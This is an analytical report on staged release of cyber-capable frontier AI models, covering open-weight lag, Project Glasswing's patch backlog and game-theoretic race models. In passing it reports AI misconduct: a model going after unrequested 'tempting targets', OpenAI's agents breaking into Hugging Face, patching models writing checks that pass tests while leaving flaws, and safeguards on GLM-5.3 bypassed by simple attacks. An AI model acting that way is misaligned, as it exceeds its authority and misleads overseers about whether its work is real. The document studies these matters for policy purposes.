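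The gap also looks different when measured in points. The four-month lag that Epoch AI found in May corresponded to 8 points on its general index, which Epoch compared to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart.

Some errors make the lag look too long. AISI did not tune its setup for the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Attackers can also afford more attempts with open-weight models, since a long run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 but $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. A subtler bias, according to the forum post, is that the first model to pass a threshold has often been a little lucky. Evaluators usually test more closed models than open ones, so the lucky model is more likely to be closed.

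For cybersecurity, developers can reasonably plan on a lead of four to seven months over open-weight models, and the lower end is the safer assumption. A developer with an unusually large advance may keep its lead longer, as Anthropic did by the stricter standard.

### How far the frontier moves during a plan

While a developer holds a model back, other models keep improving. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures this improvement with time horizons. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time each task takes a person. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that the model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a ten-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person ten hours.

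On its original set of tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 109 days, or about 3.6 months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR in November that models were still improving fast. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, over a plan of *T* months the longest task that frontier models can handle grows by a factor of

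2^(*T* / 3.6).

For a nine-month plan, the growth factor is 2^2.5, or about 5.7. If the best models had a horizon of ten hours at the start, the best models at the end would have a horizon of about 57 hours. The factor is 1.2 for a one-month wait and 1.5 for a two-month wait.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time, which is uncertain. When METR added new tasks to its set in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time for the same period fell to 89 days. At that rate, nine months brings an 8.4-fold increase.

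For cyber tasks alone, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026, which give factors of 2.2 and 3.8. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. AISI could not say by how much, because its longest task takes an expert 12 hours and the two models solved nearly all the long ones. AISI also requires success 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's headline figure, and allows each model only a small budget of text per task. According to a summary of another study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when researchers let it retry its failed tasks with a larger budget.

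These trends come mostly from work that a computer can check. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An exploit is easy to check because it either works or fails, so the fast trend is probably the relevant one for models developers have held back. A plan concerned with persuasion or bad advice should rely less on that trend.

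A given lag also represents a larger capability gap when progress is faster. Suppose the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every eight months, and open-weight models are eight months behind. They can then handle tasks half as long as frontier models can. The same is true if the doubling time and the lag both fall to four months. The fall in AISI's estimate of the lag from 6–10 months to 4–7 means defenders have less time, but it does not show that open-weight models have moved closer to the frontier in capability.

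### Stage length compared with lead

When the lead is *L* months, a restricted stage of *T* months keeps a capability scarce for min(*T*, *L*) months. The table uses stages of 1, 2 and 9 months, which are close to OpenAI's 27 days before Astra's first customers, Anthropic's 63 days before Fable 5, and the length of the GPT-2 release. The one-month lead represents a fast closed rival with weak safeguards, and the longer leads represent open-weight models. Percentages show the share of the stage during which the capability is scarce.

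| Restricted stage | Lead of 1 month | Lead of 4 months | Lead of 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month (100%) | 1 month (100%) | 1 month (100%) |
| 2 months | 1 month (50%) | 2 months (100%) | 2 months (100%) |
| 9 months | 1 month (11%) | 4 months (44%) | 7 months (78%) |

A nine-month stage is longer than every lead in the table, so it restricts the capability for the whole lead, but the developer's own customers then spend some months waiting for something that others can already use. A two-month stage always ends before open-weight models catch up, but the capability could then become widely available two to five months before those models match it, unless the safeguards on the public version hold.

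A developer does not know which of the three leads it has. If it thinks them equally likely, a one-month stage yields 1 month of scarcity on average, a two-month stage 1.7 months, and a nine-month stage 4 months. Each extra month helps only if the lead is still running. On that assumption, the second month of waiting has a two-thirds chance of helping, the fifth has a one-third chance, and the eighth has none. The sensible length therefore depends on what the developer loses by waiting each extra month. A developer that watches its rivals can also stop waiting once the lead has ended, which a fixed schedule does not allow.

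### What shortens or lengthens a lead

Followers can catch up faster through distillation, but they need the better model's answers to train on. A restricted stage therefore delays copying, and general availability allows any customer missed by the filters and account checks to do it. But one company's restriction has a limited effect. From late April, a follower without access to Mythos Preview could still train on the answers of GPT-5.5. There is little public evidence on how much of the followers' progress comes from copying.

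The leaders' large advantage in computing power has given them a surprisingly short lead. About 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, where the strongest open-weight developers are based, according to the November issue of the same newsletter (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*). Yet by Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with less than a tenth of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-5, and the model scored within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after OpenAI released it. The figure for GPT-5 is speculative, but the gap in computing power is so large that even a sizeable error would not close it. Followers may need less computing power because techniques have improved in the meantime, or because they know what is achievable.

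A leader may also pull ahead by using its own models for research. METR examined this at Anthropic in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's main finding as progress at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

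If such a speed-up stayed with the leader, ordinary measurements would be slow to show it. Suppose a follower is five months behind and only the leader doubles its pace. Six months later, the leader has made twelve months of progress at the old rate and the follower six. The leader passed the follower's current level five and a half months ago, so the lag seems hardly to have changed. But the follower now needs eleven months to reach the leader's current level. A developer that used the five-and-a-half-month figure as a forecast would end its restricted stage much too early. However, if the leader sells its best models, other developers can use them as research tools and gain some of the speed-up too.

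Finally, followers can choose to wait. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but at first gave it only to trusted partners, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reported that a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, said they knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously cited safety in public as a reason to delay releasing weights. Ament and colleagues describe GLM-5.3 as widely available and date its release to August. If they mean the weights, Z.ai's restricted stage lasted at most 17 days.

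Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring protect only the version that Z.ai hosts. The training also held up poorly in Anthropic's simulated tests, where simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The delay therefore gave defenders about two weeks, roughly a tenth of the time that had passed since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

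Moonshot left a similar interval, though it is not known to have given safety as the reason. It released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI tested the model during that interval and published their first results on 23 July. This gave defenders an independent account of what Kimi K3 could do before they had to assume that attackers could run it on their own machines.

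## Whether the time gained is used

A lead protects people only if defenders act on it. They have to find flaws, report them to whoever maintains the software, repair them and get users to install the repairs, all before attackers have a comparable model. The best-documented attempt is Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026. It found flaws very quickly. But most of the flaws it reported in open-source software, where outsiders can follow the results, were still unrepaired in November.

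### Discovery

By 22 May, six weeks after the launch, Anthropic reported that its roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

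Public records also show a jump. Epoch AI counted high- and critical-severity CVEs (entries in the standard public catalogue of software flaws) at 21 notable organisations. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI expected the count to keep growing, because flaws often enter the catalogue some time after they are discovered.

Restricted access may not explain the jump, since Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in free use. An organisation could find 3.6 times the baseline number of flaws by tripling its spending on searches and finding 1.2 times as many flaws per dollar, or by spending the same amount and finding 3.6 times as many per dollar. Without the partners' spending figures, outsiders cannot tell which happened. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said it had done a year's worth of penetration testing (simulated attacks on its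 own systems) in under three weeks, but it credited frontier models in general, including OpenAI's.

The data-transfer tool curl offers a partial check, because its maintainers had already searched it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one vulnerability in it, of low severity, and curl maintainer Daniel Stenberg saw no evidence that the model found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had. The start-up AISLE says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery was probably mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better. Both save time for the people who check the findings, who are in short supply.

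If spending explains most of the rise, the partners' work during the restricted stage was still useful, but Anthropic could have funded much of it using a public model. Business customers using the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Later figures will be even harder to interpret. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic promised another $35 million in credits for open-source security and began scanning business customers' code with Mythos 5. Those customers see the results but cannot use the model directly.

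### Reporting and repair

Anthropic itself scans open-source software and publishes its progress on a dashboard. Companies often fix their own products without publishing comparable counts. The table combines Anthropic's May update, dashboard figures quoted the next day in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and November figures from Anthropic (2026).

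| Anthropic's open-source scans | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of possible flaws reported | 7% | 13% |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of possible flaws reported to a maintainer and the share of reported flaws that were patched both roughly doubled, but in November each was still only about one in eight.

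The first delay comes from checking the findings. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to reproduce each flaw, judge its severity and write a report. By November they had reviewed 6,376 findings, only a sixth of the total, and confirmed 94.2% of those. The confirmed findings include flaws that someone had already reported and others that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic calls this human review "the rate limiting step" and says it has confirmed many flaws that it has not yet had the capacity to report.

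The second delay comes from maintainers, many of them volunteers. By May, some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Maintainers had by then patched 75 of 530 high- or critical-severity flaws (14%) and about 2% of the less serious ones. Between the two dates in the table, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month and maintainers patched about 100, so the number of reported but unpatched flaws tripled from about 1,500 to 4,500.

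That backlog overstates the danger somewhat. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers without outside review, so some are false alarms. But Anthropic found that many reported flaws duplicated its other findings and stopped counting these duplicates in November, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher. The firm, which sells vulnerability data, counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the public ledger behind the dashboard. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported the same count, which is about 4% of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. The number of fixed flaws had grown by just 15 since Garrity's (2026) September count for the firm, while Anthropic had added nearly 12,000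 findings.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that this figure is so much lower than Anthropic's 629 because Anthropic counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, even if they never answered the report. Only 217 of those have the status "fixed" in the ledger. The 629 is the better measure of repair, because a patch helps users whether or not anyone replied to Anthropic. Even by that count, maintainers had patched only about one reported flaw in eight.

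In May, the security expert Bruce Schneier had already complained about the small number of patches. He also objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic withheld details and asked the public to trust it. The company cannot describe unpatched flaws without helping attackers. The cryptographic hashes in its ledger let outsiders check its claims later, but nobody can yet use them to judge whether the thousands of hidden findings matter.

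### Attempts to speed up repair

In October, Anthropic tried to shorten the first delay by offering a free scanning service to open-source projects that sign up. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) presents the service as a response to the shortage of human reviewers. Projects get reports straight from the model, so the maintainers have to check them instead. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed and says the service suits those that can keep up with verified reports.

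The curl project rejected 19 of 34 published reports from the service as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine, according to VulnCheck. Cornelißen traces part of this account to a LinkedIn post by Stenberg. Because of the volume of reports from all sources, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only in public since 26 October, so attackers can read them too.

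Cornelißen runs a much smaller scanning project that checks every finding and attaches reproducible proof before contacting a maintainer. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. He is describing his own work, and 120 reports are easier to handle than thousands. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that maintainers fix more when they receive fewer, better reports.

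AI could also write the patches, but early results are poor for difficult flaws. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six complex, high-impact vulnerabilities. They used the versions that OpenAI and Anthropic offer to vetted defenders, and varied the instructions and the amount of feedback. A patch counted as successful if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing how the program behaved. Both models had a low success rate. They often repaired only some of the affected code, or added checks that passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. Six hard cases are weak evidence about routine repairs, and newer models may do better, but a skilled engineer still has to review patches for flaws like these.

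Companies with paid engineers moved faster, which Anthropic attributes mainly to the fact that they fix their own code and don't need to coordinate with an outside volunteer. By May, Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and Microsoft expected the number of patches it released to keep growing. The restricted stage therefore seems to have helped large software companies most, even though many of them build on the open-source code where repairs were slowest.

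### Installation

A patch protects users only after they install it. Anthropic notes that the patches it counts may not be widely installed, and its dashboard has no figures on installation. One flaw, in the cryptography library wolfSSL, would let an attacker convincingly impersonate a bank's website. The library's maintainers have fixed the flaw, but billions of devices use wolfSSL, and each remains exposed until it receives the new version.

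Researchers conventionally publish a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch comes out if that is sooner, so that users have time to update. In May Anthropic said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, though so early in the project this figure must leave out most of the slow cases. Allowing two weeks for the patch and 45 days for installation gives 59 days. The restricted stage before Fable 5 lasted 63 days, so at that pace only flaws that partners reported in the first four days could have been patched, and the patches installed, before the public release.

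If Fable 5's filters worked, defenders had until 14 August, when Z.ai announced the open-weight model GLM-5.3. That moves the deadline for reporting a flaw to its maintainer to 16 June. Many more reports met this later deadline, but a patch that took the full 90 days would have come six days too late even if a partner had reported the flaw on the day Glasswing began.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to expect a surge of urgent updates, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. It recommended automatic updates where possible. Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* quotes the NCSC's warning that some old technology no longer receives updates, so its owners must replace it or bring it back into support. A few more months of restricted access do little for a hospital that can't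 afford to replace such equipment.

### Attacks in autumn 2026

Software makers released patches at record rates over the summer without a comparable rise in attacks, Martin reported on 22 September in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). Experts had still not observed a matching rise in exploitation by 3 November, Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). The Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October.

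Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The two statements may be compatible, since victims take time to discover and report attacks, and an AI-assisted attack does not have to exploit a newly found flaw.

According to the NCSC, attackers were using AI agent software built for authorised security testing, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted ones. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new. The agency's examples were a forgotten key and an unprotected API, which an agent can now find in minutes. It judged that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

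Restricting Mythos Preview could have done little about attacks of this kind, because they did not depend on its most advanced abilities. A patch from a Glasswing partner would not have helped a victim who had left a key exposed. These organisations could have prepared over the spring and summer without access to a frontier model, but they needed staff and money to do it. Even with access, they would have found AI harder to use than attackers do. Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, argued in September that autonomous AI defences were not yet mature enough to rely on.

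The NCSC's evidence probably underrepresents skilled attackers. The NCSC described current tools as noisy and easy to detect, so its cases could be missing quieter attackers with stronger models.

### What would have happened anyway

Neither the rise in recorded flaws nor the rise in attacks proves whether staging worked, because neither series includes a comparable group of organisations that went through 2026 without a restricted stage. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, defenders would also have used it to find many flaws, perhaps more, since far more of them would have had access. Attackers would have had access too, and attacks might have risen earlier or further than they did.

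Exploitation figures have the same problem, because a low figure could mean either that the danger was exaggerated or that defenders repaired the flaws before attackers learned of them. VulnCheck traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, found that attackers had exploited only two, and took this as a sign that the company had exaggerated the danger.

Some repairs would clearly have happened without Glasswing. In June VulnCheck noticed that several patches in the ledger seemed to predate Anthropic's reports. AISLE had found and fixed one flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic reported it.

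Researchers could get closer to an answer by using a later open-weight model to search software as it was before the Glasswing repairs. If the model found a flaw that had since been repaired, attackers could probably have found it by then too, so the early repair would have mattered. Researchers could also compare Glasswing partners with similar companies that had the same budget but only public models, to separate the effect of access from the effect of spending.

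### What developers did with their own time

A delay also gives the developer time to improve its own safeguards. The clearest published figures come from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI held back from 7 August to 3 September 2026. Astra refused 91.5% of trick requests for cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got past the model's own refusals fell by about four fifths.

An attacker can try more than once, however. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeded would be

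1 − 0.915^*n*,

which passes one half at eight attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other layers of protection, but this shows why a developer also needs to watch for repeated attempts. OpenAI extended its monitoring of high-risk users to cover more context and made the model refuse a broader range of requests from those accounts.

OpenAI also reported progress against harmful actions that no user had asked for. GPT-5.6 Sol had gone after tempting targets in about half of tests, while Astra ignored them. OpenAI ran those tests without its usual cyber safeguards, so the results do not show how the older model behaved for customers. In another test, an automated reviewer blocked one of Astra's actions, and Astra never tried to get around the decision.

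These results show that Astra was safer than its predecessor, but not that the delay made it safer. They compare two different models, and OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects, some of which changed the earliest phase of training. Much of the improvement may therefore have existed before 7 August. To measure what the delay achieved, OpenAI would have to publish results for Astra from the start and end of the delay.

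OpenAI's work to secure its training systems is easier to date, because the company did much of it during the two-week pause after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards it already used for customers would have prevented the break-in. If so, part of the work that needed time was applying existing protections to its own training and testing, which it could have done before the break-in.

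## What waiting costs the developer

Holding a model back gives defenders and safety teams time, but the developer loses business for much of that time. How much it loses affects whether it will keep to a plan to wait after a rival launches. The loss is hard to measure because nobody can observe what the developer would have earned by releasing sooner. Economists have modeled the choice between waiting and releasing, and two well-known delays from 2022 offer a rough check on their work.

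### What a developer gives up

The most obvious cost is lost sales. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) explains that this loss can outlast the delay, because companies build AI models into their daily work and AI assistants learn their users' habits and preferences. A customer who has settled on a rival must give that up to switch back.

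Delay also deprives the developer of feedback from users, whose prompts and corrections reveal unusual requests that its staff would not have thought of. This feedback helps improve the model and attract more users. Choi and colleagues acknowledge research suggesting that this advantage is weaker when rivals can get similar data, or when extra data soon stops helping. The developer still keeps one important benefit while it waits, because its staff can use the unreleased model to write code and build the next one.

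Investors and staff may lose patience too. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic's backers might reasonably be anxious about how long the company would take to make a profit, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted revenue of up to $70 billion in 2028. A developer that waits may also have less influence over industry norms, since customers and regulators tend to judge what is normal by the products already on sale.

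These costs differ in how long they last, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose a developer holds a model back for *T* months. General availability would have brought in *N* a month. Meanwhile, the same customers spend *O* a month on the developer's older models, and restricted users pay *P* a month. If customers who leave for good would have spent *S* in later months, the delay costs

*T* × (*N* − *O* − *P*) + *S*.

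With *N* = 100, *O* = 80 and *P* = 5, a two-month delay costs 30 plus *S*. If 5% of customers leave and each would otherwise have stayed another year, *S* is 60, twice the temporary loss. These numbers are invented, but they show why a developer with a good older model may worry more about customers switching than about the sales it misses during the delay.

### A worked example

How much a developer loses by waiting also depends on what its rivals do. Suppose two developers have each finished a model and must choose between releasing it now and waiting for better safeguards. The payoffs are again only illustrative. Each developer gets 10 if both wait and 6 if both release. If only one releases, it gets 12 and the other gets 3.

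Each developer then does better by releasing, whatever the other does. If the rival waits, releasing brings 12 instead of 10, and if the rival releases, it brings 6 instead of 3. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both release and get 6, although both would get 10 if they both waited.

The table shows how other payoffs change the result. An outcome is stable if neither developer could do better by changing only its own choice.

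| Payoffs | If the rival waits | If the rival releases | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | Wait 10, release 12 | Wait 3, release 6 | Both release |
| Lone releaser gets 9 | Wait 10, release 9 | Wait 3, release 6 | Both wait, or both release |
| Lone releaser gets 9, lone waiter gets 7 | Wait 10, release 9 | Wait 7, release 6 | Both wait |
| Lone waiter gets 7 | Wait 10, release 12 | Wait 7, release 6 | One waits and one releases |

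Liability for harm or a shared review period could lower the lone releaser's payoff from 12 to 9. Each developer would then do best by matching its rival, so its choice would depend on how likely it thinks the rival is to wait. If it puts that probability at *p*, it expects 10*p* + 3(1 − *p*) from waiting and 9*p* + 6(1 − *p*) from releasing, so waiting is better only if *p* is above three quarters. A developer that thought its rival 70% likely to wait would release, even though both would be better off if both waited.

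Income from restricted access could raise the waiting developer's payoff from 3 to 7. Together with the lower payoff for releasing alone, this makes waiting the better choice in every case. Without that lower payoff, the income ensures only that one developer waits, because its rival can still get 12 by releasing.

The drug industry shows that such changes can work. Drug companies compete hard to reach the market first, but according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), they rarely compete by cutting safety. Regulators require extensive testing before sale, companies are liable for harm, and patients and doctors strongly prefer proven medicines. Patents also protect drug companies' inventions during years of trials. AI customers find safety harder to judge, and an AI developer has little protection against a rival that builds a comparable model while it waits, so approval rules alone would probably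 restrain AI developers less.

### When waiting is stable

Choi and colleagues derive the same three outcomes, from both releasing to both waiting, in a more detailed model. Each of two firms can release immediately, or test its model first and release it in a second period. An untested model is unsafe with probability *λ*. In each period, a safe model earns 1 for a firm that has the market to itself. An unsafe one costs the firm *L*. On average, releasing an untested model therefore brings

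*E* = (1 − *λ*) − *λL*

in the first period. If *E* is negative and tests catch every unsafe model, the two firms would earn most in total by both testing first. But a firm that releases alone keeps a share *k* of the market, more than half, after its rival arrives. If the firms value both periods equally, going first is worth an extra

*G* = *q* × (*k* − ½),

where *q* is the probability that both models are safe. Releasing immediately is always better if *G* is larger than the expected loss (*E* without its minus sign). Waiting is always better if *G* is less than half the expected loss. Between these limits, each firm does best by copying the other. The limit is half because firms that release together share the market, and so each bears only half the loss.

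For example, suppose a model is unsafe with probability 55%, *L* is 1, and the two models are so alike that both are safe or both are unsafe. The expected loss is 0.10 and *q* is 0.45. If the first firm keeps 80% of the market, *G* is 0.135 and both firms rush. At 70%, *G* is 0.09, and both rushing and both waiting are stable. At 60%, *G* is 0.045 and both wait. Liability can have the same effect as a weaker first-mover advantage. If the first firm still keeps 80%, raising *L* to 1.2 makes waiting stable when the rival also waits, and raising it to 1.5 makes waiting better whatever the rival does.

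These results depend on reliable tests. When tests are poor and the models are similar, a firm may prefer to let its rival release first and learn from what goes wrong, so firms may release later than would be best for them jointly. Choi and colleagues also assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe model before it does further harm, which is plausible for a hosted model but not for one with published weights.

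In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the choice is how fast to develop, and firms can respond to each other over time. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed speed *g*, where 1 is the fastest that a firm can develop. If the better model gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate *α* and shrinks with its rival's at rate *β*. The result depends on the effective hazard *h*, a single number that summarises how dangerous racing is:

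- If *h* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is stable and lasting restraint is not.
- If *h* is between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, both are stable.
- If *h* is higher still, restraint is stable and racing is not.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = ½, the limits are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh set *h* at 0.9, where both firms would be better off if both paced themselves. But a leader that slows down for a while against a rival that keeps racing earns a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races too. The difference is only 1.5%, but it makes racing the better choice for the leader when its rival won't slow down.

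The key assumption is that a disaster ruins both firms. That fits a loss of control over AI much better than hacking. If criminals use a model to attack hospitals, its developer may face lawsuits and bad publicity, but both firms will probably stay in business. For cyber capabilities, the danger to developers themselves may therefore be too small to keep them holding back without liability or regulation.

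### More rivals and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the earliest formal models of an AI race, which covers safety effort rather than release dates. Each of *n* teams has a random skill level between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where it does not care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

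If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, cutting safety slightly raises a team's chance of winning by 1/*μ* for each unit cut. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*. The extra danger matters only if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/*n*. Teams cut safety until the gain equals the danger, so that

*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or full safety if this is above 1. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, the probability of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

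Armstrong and colleagues found one exception to the rule that more teams make disaster more likely. Extra teams can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than cutting corners. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With *e* at 0.5 and *μ* at 6, their formula gives a 2.1% chance of disaster with two teams and 0.5% with five.

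Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's skill. With two teams and *μ* and *e* both at 1, telling everyone how skilled all the teams are raises the probability of disaster from 50% to 67%. Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion about openness. In their middle range, a longer lag between building a model and deploying it makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger secret lead before its rival responds. The results differ because Armstrong and colleagues let teams choose only once, so a team that learns of a close rival can respond only by cutting safety. Firms that meet repeatedly can use the same information to check that their rival is still holding back. Staged release looks more like the repeated case, so the argument for openness is probably more relevant.

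In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), three competing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A rule that set the same pace for all of them would lengthen this to 69 months. But Gan took the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the laboratories would choose that speed. The model therefore estimates how much a common rule would slow laboratories that race that fast, but it is not independent evidence that they will.

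Gan's explanation for the speed has a similar weakness. At the assumed pace, each extra month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard by 0.083. Impatience and indifference to harm to others would explain turning down a reduction of only 0.0075. Gan attributes the rest to the contest for commercial leadership, but it would also include the effect of any other motive missing from the model.

Gan finds that each laboratory races harder as the number of laboratories grows, because each bears a smaller share of the danger it adds. This result assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given pace does not depend on the number of laboratories. If each laboratory instead brings its own danger, each may devote less computing power to research as rivals arrive, although the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

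Gan also finds that one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, though it still reduces the risk somewhat because rivals in the model partly slow down in response. This finding is relevant to Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, as saying that unilateral restraint "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals kept advancing. Gan's result supports only the weaker claim that acting alone helps much less than a common rule would.

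People may also race for reasons that profit calculations leave out. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose between safe and unsafe development under three levels of risk. Falling behind made participants more likely to choose unsafe development. If companies behave the same way, a developer is most likely to abandon its release plan just after a rival overtakes it.

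### Do rivals release together?

Qi models when competing developers release and predicts that they will do so at almost the same time. Quality improves with development time, but the first firm to release takes a share *α* of the market, leaving 1 − *α* for the other. Qi finds the earliest moment, *t*\*, at which releasing first gives the same payoff as releasing second at a later date, and concludes that both firms release then.

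This does not follow, because the model implies one early release and one much later, rather than a cluster. Two firms that release together split the market equally, so each gets less than it would by leading or by following. With Qi's example values, *t*\* is 0.38 and the first firm takes 70% of the market. Releasing together would give each firm a payoff of about 0.153. A firm that let its rival go first and released a better model at time 2.40 would get about 0.215, or 40% more. An appendix mentions that firms might choose at random to deal with ties, but a tie would still give each firm less than following.

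Qi's real-world evidence for clusters is weak as well. Qi says xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models within six days in November 2025, but the dates given run from the 12th to the 24th. Segreto counted 24 flagship releases that year. If those releases had fallen on random days, one would expect about one run of four releases within 12 days, so this cluster could easily be a coincidence.

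Qi also argues that developers release earlier when they have more rivals. In this extension, Qi assumes that the leader keeps the same share however many firms compete, and the followers split the rest. If the leader has 70%, a follower gets 30% when there are two firms but only 10% when there are four, so firms release sooner to avoid being followers. But new rivals would probably take customers from the leader too. If four firms had 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, the leader would get twice a follower's share, compared with 2.3 times when there were two firms. Under Qi's condition, the first release would then come later than with two firms.

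The paper's proof implies that a fixed, compulsory wait between finishing a model and releasing it would delay the release without changing the model or when developers finish it. The wait reduces the value of leading and of following by the same proportion, so the two values are still equal at the same moment. This contradicts the paper's claim that developers would rush to finish sooner and produce a worse model. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect government review periods to lower quality.

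### How long a restricted stage should last

Even without a rival, a developer must weigh the benefit of giving defenders a head start against the cost of delaying wider release. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this as a contest over software flaws. Defenders have more steps to complete than attackers, so giving both sides a better model leaves defenders little better off. Giving it to defenders first helps them, because attackers must keep using the older model.

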